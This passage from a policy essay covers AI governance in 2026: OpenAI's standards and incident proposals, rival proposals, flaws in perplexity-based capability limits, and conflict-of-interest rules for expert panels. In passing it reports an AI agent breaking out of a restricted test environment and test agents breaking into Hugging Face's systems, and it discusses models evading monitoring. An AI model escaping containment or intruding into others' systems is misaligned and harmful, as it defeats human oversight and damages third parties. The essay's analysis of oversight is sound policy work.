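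The plan could also affect diplomacy soon. American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, Curi (2026) expected industry's recommendations to heavily influence the American approach. If the two governments adopted OpenAI's severity levels, the company would, without attending the talks, have helped decide which incidents the United States reports to China.

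China might still distrust measurements from a process run through a US government office. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raised this possibility on the day of the announcement. None of the institutes on OpenAI's list is Chinese.

### Companies and the network of institutes

Governments launched the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members are government institutes and offices, so companies have no seat or vote. Companies matter to the network mainly because they supply the models it tests.

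The institutes did not need special access for their first joint exercise because they tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement. OpenAI has testing partnerships with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it reports that their work led to improvements in its systems, including its safeguards against biological misuse.

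These partnerships give a company some indirect influence over the network, because it can choose which institutes get access to its newest models. A developer has more reason to give access to the American and British institutes, which have experienced testers and the backing of influential governments, than to Kenya's. Smaller institutes may then have to approve shared methods that they have never tried on the most capable systems.

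### What other developers have proposed

Anthropic has asked for stronger national powers over AI models than OpenAI has proposed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that analysed OpenAI's June plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in June 2026 like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

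In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggested three measurements: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. The first two closely match OpenAI's first two areas. Anthropic published its own figures and planned to have outside evaluators monitor them. Its proposals mainly concern national regulators and evaluators, and do not describe a role for the company in an international body.

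Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called in July for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to the news agency AFP, he said its funding should "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers.

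Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then worked on the idea together. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

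Without government oversight, the authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules. An AI company could refuse to join the new authority, or leave when a standard became expensive. The published accounts do not explain what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

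Some smaller developers have the opposite objection, that the plan might give the largest companies too much power. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these laboratories and so has its own interest in the dispute, but a standard that only the richest companies can afford to meet would also hurt Cohere's customers.

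In 2023, Microsoft and the three companies behind the planned authority founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety practices for advanced models.

#### China's proposed organisation

The best-known Chinese proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It would coordinate countries' approaches to AI and give poorer countries better access to the technology, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The initial announcement did not define a role for companies.

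If the organisation writes standards, Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could influence them by advising their government, much as OpenAI advises the US government. Developers that sell worldwide might then have to meet two sets of standards. Writing standards in ISO's AI committee may be a better way to avoid this, since China and the United States both vote and send engineers there.

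The Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others in signing voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so the companies largely decide for themselves how dangerous a model has to be before they must stop developing or deploying it.

### The call for limits in November

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

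The call gives no international body a role. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the call does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they proposed no institution for making that decision.

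They argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In September an AI agent had broken out of a restricted test environment at OpenAI. The company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and Constantin quotes its statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is a good argument for a common limit, but also for having someone outside the companies enforce it, because a company that secretly broke the agreement would gain an advantage over those that kept it.

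Less than three months earlier, Lehane had asked governments to set the thresholds for slowing or stopping. OpenAI has not abandoned that idea. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint mainly about cyber defence, combines collective action by laboratories with government measures that would help with monitoring and encourage international collaboration. It leaves the details of how to pace AI development to a later paper.

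| Proposal | Who would check companies? | Could anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | An international authority | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2 June 2026 | CAISI and certified outside assessors | CAISI could not |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A US government testing regime | Yes |
| OpenAI, 21 September 2026 | Each government would decide | Only under national law |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Certified outside auditors | Not settled |
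| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

### How a unit of measurement can decide who passes

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. For a passage of N pieces, let p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on be the probabilities that it gave to the pieces that actually came next. Then:

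loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would forbid a company's models from scoring below a certain number.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

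One difficulty is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the training stage where it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore make a model much more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without changing its loss.

The unit of text used to measure perplexity also matters. Suppose two companies have models that predict the same passage equally well, but the first company's model reads text in pieces twice as long as the second's. If the first model has a perplexity of 16 per piece, the second has a perplexity of 4, because two short pieces cover the same text as one long piece and 4 × 4 = 16. A limit that forbids perplexity below 8 would stop the second company and let the first continue, although their models are equally good at the task.

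Engineers can fix this by measuring loss per character, but they would still have to choose the test passage. A model trained mostly on Chinese text would probably look less capable than it is on an English passage, so a limit based on that passage would let its developer build a more capable model before reaching it. Companies usually want high scores on ability tests, but under a limit they would benefit from looking less capable, so each would have a reason to prefer a passage that its own model predicts badly.

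### Who should define the measures?

The case for letting developers draft the measurements is strongest for automated AI research. The companies hold most of the evidence, and Kaplan noted that they rarely share data such as loss curves. A government office writing a standard from public information might set a threshold that no company had reached, or one that they had all passed a year earlier.

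But the companies have no settled method that could become a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that there are no agreed ways yet to evaluate recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and that OpenAI's June plan would have CAISI develop them with the companies it measures. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. A standard written now would therefore have to favour some interpretations over others, and companies would have an interest in which ones it favoured.

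Suppose AI writes 90 per cent of a company's code, while people choose every experiment. The company is 90 per cent automated if a standard measures code, but zero per cent if it measures decisions about experiments. A rule that requires extra safeguards above 50 per cent would apply only under the first definition. Both definitions are defensible, and an engineer from the company could sincerely argue for the one that suits her employer.

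OpenAI, for example, changed its definition of an incident during 2026. In June, it wanted companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. A law that used June's wording might not have covered the break-in, because it happened during a test. By September, OpenAI also wanted international standards for incidents before deployment, an official told Curi. Lehane also supported prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or evaluation.

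OpenAI's experience improved the definition, and outsiders might have taken longer to see the gap. But a government that copied the June version would have exempted the kind of incident that OpenAI was about to have. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this. A company can easily overlook a risk in its own work, which is one reason it should not be the only author of a standard.

Governments can take too long to settle definitions even when AI companies aren't involved. The Institute for Security and Technology gave the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A company's draft can save time, as long as someone in government can find its flaws.

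On balance, the evidence supports asking companies for methods and data while leaving definitions and thresholds to governments. This division only works if governments employ people who understand the methods. Otherwise, an official who has to set the threshold in the company's unit of measurement could choose a perplexity limit of 8 without realising which developer it would stop.

The Institute's analysis suggests that governments could acquire such people by assessing frontier laboratories themselves. OpenAI's June plan relies on a new industry of private assessors, but there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might be able to do the work faster and more independently. Its staff would then learn how the measurements work on real models, and could bring that knowledge to the international network when the institutes decide which methods to share.

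## Rules that let a conflicted expert help without judging

Governments that set their own AI thresholds still need advice from people who understand the measurements, many of whom work or used to work for AI companies. International bodies in other fields have faced the same problem for decades. Some exclude experts with company ties, while others admit them after reviewing their declarations of interests. A cancer research agency lets these experts share what they know but not take part in the final judgement.

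### Exclusion: the EU's scientific panel

The European Union's scientific panel on AI advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. The panel's 60 members help develop tests, advise on which models pose serious risks, and can send the office a formal alert about a model if a majority agrees. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June, along with a separate advisory forum that includes industry.

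The AI Act's *Article 68* requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a member may not work for a provider or have a contract with one if this could affect the member's independence. An earlier draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). Under the final version, work for a think tank or a copyright holder does not automatically disqualify an expert.

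The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked candidates to declare their jobs over the previous five years, but only current jobs could disqualify them. A researcher could therefore leave a frontier company one week and apply the next. Two members on the Commission's list, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work for OpenAI, so the panel has some inside knowledge of a frontier company without including any of its current employees.

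Conflicts from contracts are harder to judge than conflicts from jobs. The panel includes Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which has an agreement to evaluate models inside OpenAI. The regulation covers a member's own contracts, but it is unclear whether it also covers those of her employer. The Commission considers conflicts when it assigns tasks, so it could avoid assigning an evaluator questions about a company her employer works with.

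Company employees can still give evidence. If at least three members ask, the panel's chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. If a company does not want to share documents, the member leading a task can, with the support of a third of the members, ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them. The office has two weeks to decide and must consider trade secrets. If it agrees, only that member and their assigned colleagues see the documents. The UN's Panel has no such power, so it would lose more by excluding company employees.

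### The argument over exclusion

Campaigners at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had wanted the EU to be stricter still. In a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It thought this made it impossible for the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts of interest, as the AI Act requires, and that the Commission would have to avoid them altogether. The ICCL quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

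ICCL also argued that a company could go to court to overturn a decision based on the panel's advice, and would win if the panel was not objectively impartial. A drug company had won on such grounds against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency in March 2024.

The usual objection to excluding conflicted experts is that it leaves fewer people who know the systems. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the AI Act negotiations, wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the best AI experts often have some link to industry, such as research grants or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought this need not be a problem for the scientific panel if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. The European drug industry's federation made a similar complaint about the medicines agency, according to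 Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*.

So far there is little sign that excluding current employees leaves a body short of people. Zenner himself reported hundreds of applicants for the EU panel. When the medicines agency tightened its rules in 2025, only four members of its committees and other groups had an interest that would have forced them to leave, and all four gave up the interest. These figures don't count experts who never applied, though. Many drug researchers work in universities and hospitals, while most people who have trained the largest AI models work for a few companies.

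ICCL's position would be much harder to put into practice, because it extends to academics whom companies have funded. The letter quoted an American official who found truly neutral academic experts increasingly rare, but it also predicted that the Commission would easily find enough of them. Both claims could be true for a panel of ten, but that seems less likely for a panel of 60.

Zenner's idea of a group that is impartial as a whole has a different weakness. If one member thinks AI is very dangerous and another thinks the danger is exaggerated, they can correct each other. But two employees of rival AI companies might not correct each other, because both employers would benefit from a report that made strict regulation seem unnecessary.

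### Admission after a review

The IPCC (2024) makes a similar distinction between bias and conflict of interest. It treats a strongly held view as a bias and handles it by choosing authors who disagree with one another. A conflict of interest exists when someone could make a "direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. Before starting work, authors disclose their jobs, investments, research funding and patents on a confidential form, which the leaders of their working group review. A conflicted author can sell the investment that creates the conflict or withdraw from the relevant discussions. Difficult cases go to a committee that includes two members with legal expertise from UN agencies.

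The committee may also make an exception for an author whose conflict nobody can resolve, if she would make a "unique contribution" and the conflict would not harm the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for making the exception. The public learns what an author declared only in this case, and the IPCC destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends.

At the World Health Organization, the staff unit that organises a meeting reviews the experts' declared interests and can consult the organisation's ethics office. It can admit an expert and announce her interest, exclude her from part of the work, or exclude her completely, and it can combine these options. Its test is whether a reasonable, well-informed person might conclude that her interest had tainted the work. The declaration form stays confidential, but the report must summarise the interests of anyone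 admitted with a significant conflict. Before the first meeting, the unit publishes the candidates' names and short biographies, normally for at least two weeks, so that outsiders can point out anything a candidate has left out.

Critics of the UN Panel have cited the European Medicines Agency's public database of declarations as a model. But the agency also bars people from serving while they work for a drug company, advise one on general matters or own shares in one (European Medicines Agency, 2024). In practice, this makes the agency more like the EU's AI panel than the IPCC.

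| Body | Who reviews the declarations? | What can the public see? | Can a current company employee be a full member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI panel | The panel's secretariat | All declarations | No |
| European Medicines Agency | Agency staff | All declarations | No |
| WHO | The unit that runs the meeting | A summary of relevant interests | Sometimes |
| IPCC | Working group leaders, then a committee | Only the exceptions | Sometimes |

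Someone also has to check the declarations. The European Medicines Agency's *2025* (2026), an annual report on independence, describes how staff compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs. They found errors in 46, or about 5 per cent, including 15 that left out recent work for a drug or device company. A later check of 225 members found 17 mismatches between a declaration and a CV or earlier declaration, none of which had led to a conflicted expert taking part.

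These were mostly honest mistakes on a complicated form. At the same rate, a panel of 40 people could expect one or two. Checking declarations against CVs takes little work for a small panel, but the declarations have to go to someone who has the CVs. Publishing the declarations lets journalists and competitors check them too.

### IARC's invited specialists

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC, 2019), part of the WHO, judges whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. For each volume of its reports, a working group of scientists without conflicts of interest reviews the evidence and agrees on a classification. The classification can be very costly for a company that sells the substance, and some of the people who know the substance best work for that company.

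IARC can admit an expert with a conflict of interest as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists take part in the working group's discussions, speaking for themselves rather than for their employers. They may draft text on exposure, which covers how industry makes and uses the substance and how people come into contact with it. They may not chair a meeting or subgroup, draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation. IARC invites them only when it needs them, and in limited numbers.

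About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes each participant's name, affiliation and a summary of their interests. The entries can be specific. For a 2018 meeting about IARC's own rules, *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) named the consulting firm that employed one participant and the beverage industry association that had paid for the firm's comments and the trip.

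IARC also restricts the evidence its working groups can use, generally to published studies. For some products, such as pesticides, companies can submit unpublished studies if they make them public by a deadline. They must release enough detail for outsiders to judge the quality of the work and whether the company has left out unfavourable results. An invited specialist therefore can't ask the group to trust a result that only her employer has seen.

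The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, objects that IARC relegates experts who work outside universities and research institutes to observer status. Observers may speak only when the chair allows it. The Council ignores the role of invited specialist, but IARC invites so few that the objection may well describe what happens to most company scientists.

This arrangement works best when the specialist's knowledge is separate from the judgement. A chemist can describe how a factory uses a solvent without judging whether the solvent causes cancer. That separation is harder in AI. How a company tests a model for deception is a matter of fact, but someone who describes the test must also choose which of its weaknesses to mention, and those weaknesses affect how reliable the result is.

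### Do company ties change votes?

The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), the economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared the financial interests of 1,379 committee members with their 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the drug's sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

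The table compares each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of members who had no ties. The last column converts the odds ratios into percentages, assuming that a member without ties would vote for the sponsor 60 per cent of the time.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
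| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| On an advisory board, only for the sponsor | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to support it, and those on its advisory board were much more likely to. For members with ties to several companies, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a modest effect. Companies may also hire advisers who already like their products, in which case the tie would partly result from the adviser's opinion rather than cause it.

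Later research points in the same direction. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2020) combined 21 studies of medical guidelines, committee reports and articles. Overall, favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest. For advisory committees alone the figure was 1.20 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.45), which narrowly missed statistical significance.

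Lurie and colleagues calculated in 2006 that excluding FDA committee members with conflicts of interest would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting they studied. A scientific panel that works by consensus does not have the protection of a majority vote, because one member can insist on milder wording.

Formal rules can also miss indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the people who speak for patients and consumers on the FDA's committees. Kanter also wrote the 2014 study. At 38 per cent of 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11 per cent of the meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.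 Often nobody disclosed the connection at the meeting. The study did not measure whether the ties changed votes, and Kanter and Mankowitz think they missed some ties.

### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

Ties to several companies may be less reassuring in AI than in Pham-Kanter's study. When an FDA committee votes on one drug, the sponsor's competitors may prefer a rejection, so an adviser with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors has no clear financial reason to vote either way. But a panel's chapter on AI risk usually concerns every frontier company, so a researcher's consulting ties to three of them might all favor a reassuring conclusion. The finding is more relevant to narrow questions, such as whether one company's safeguards are worse than another's.

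The study also provides little evidence about employees. The FDA's voting members mostly worked at universities and hospitals and had side income from companies, while a company scientist on an AI panel depends on one firm for her salary, her career and often much of her wealth. The large effect among members of the sponsor's advisory boards suggests that close involvement matters, so the effect for employees could be even larger. But nobody seems to have measured it on an AI panel, which would be difficult because panels publish agreed texts rather than votes.

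An AI company employee's conflict of interest could lead them to either understate or overstate danger in a chapter. Some employees joined because they were worried about the dangers of AI, and a company that markets itself as careful can benefit financially from alarming findings about AI in general. Because the bias could run in either direction, it is harder to correct by discounting what the employee says.

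None of these studies measured whether the conflicted experts were right. An adviser who knows a drug well might vote for it because it works. The FDA evidence is a good reason to keep people with close ties to a company out of the final judgement, but it does not show that a committee would do better without hearing from them.

### One chapter under each rule

Suppose a scientific panel is writing a chapter on loss of control, meaning situations where AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. The panel will describe how companies monitor their AI agents, review the evidence on whether models can evade monitoring, and judge how serious the danger is. One proposed author designs monitoring systems at a frontier company and owns shares in it.

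| Rule | Can she write the description of monitoring? | Can she discuss the evidence? | Can she help make the judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI panel | No, but she can testify at a hearing | Only at the hearing | No |
| European Medicines Agency | No, but she can testify | Only in her testimony | No |
| WHO, with partial exclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| IPCC, with an exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
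| IARC | Yes | Yes, but she can't draft that part | No |

Under the EU's rule, the panel could question the expert at a hearing, where she would probably say only what her company had approved. The panel's best source might be the company's documents, if 20 of the 60 members supported a request and the AI Office agreed. The panel could have faced this situation in October, when it held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor models.

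The medicines agency would call her an "expert witness". She could answer questions in writing or in person, but only during the part of the meeting that the company concerned attends, and she would leave before the members began their discussion. This protects the discussion well, but she could not correct a misunderstanding that arose after she left unless the members called her back.

WHO staff would first have to decide whether partially excluding the expert was enough. They might exclude her completely, because her job and shares relate directly to the chapter. If they let her take part, she could explain the evidence to the other authors and then leave before they agreed on their conclusion. The final report would disclose her employer and shareholding.

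The IPCC's reviewers would probably ask her to sell the shares, but her salary would still give her a conflict of interest. They could let her stay as a full author only if her contribution was unique. The panel would need to consider why it was unique, since several former company employees may have the same skill in designing monitoring systems. If she is unique because she knows her employer's unpublished results, she probably can't share them, so the panel would accept the conflict for little benefit.

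Under IARC's rules for invited specialists, she would write the description of monitoring and stay for the discussion, but she would not help judge how serious the danger was. If her co-authors relied on a test that was easy to cheat, she could explain the flaw. She would still have considerable influence, because she would choose what to describe and could argue with the people who made the judgement. IARC reduces this influence by having other members review the drafts and making the whole group responsible for the final text. An AI panel could also ask a former employee of a rival company to check her section for omissions.

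Of these rules, IARC's makes the most use of an AI company's expert without letting her judge her employer's products. The UN's Panel requires her to declare her interests, but the resolution that created it would still let her help write the conclusion. IARC's rule on evidence would be harder to adopt. If her company had found that one of its models could evade monitoring, the panel could use the result only after the company published it in enough detail to check. This would stop the company from supplying a reassuring figure that nobody could test, but it would also exclude a serious warning that the company wanted to keep secret.

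### After she leaves the company

Many AI researchers have worked for a frontier company, so rules on former employees may affect more people than rules on current ones. The EU panel and the IPCC would both admit a researcher as soon as she left the company. WHO treats interests from the previous four years as current. The medicines agency restricts former employees for three years, mainly on work that involves the former employer's products, and they cannot chair one of its scientific committees during that time.

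A three-year restriction suits drug regulation, where a committee can find another expert for one company's product. On an AI panel, it could exclude a former AI company employee from most of the chapter on loss of control, and her knowledge of monitoring would be badly out of date by the time it ended. Her shares are a better reason for caution, because she may keep them after she leaves the company. The EU panel's form covers investments, but its regulation does not expressly ban them. The medicines agency bars anyone who still owns shares in a drug company. Copying that rule could be expensive for former employees of private AI companies, who often can't sell their shares freely.

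Conflict rules can also cover future jobs. The IPCC treats a pending job application as a current interest, but not the possibility of applying. The medicines agency requires members to report that they intend to join a company, even before they sign a contract, and immediately removes them from its work. Two members reported such plans in 2025. An AI panel would probably need this rule more than the medicines agency does, because a few companies offer many of the best-paid jobs in the field. A professor negotiating with one of them also has a conflict that her current affiliation does not show.
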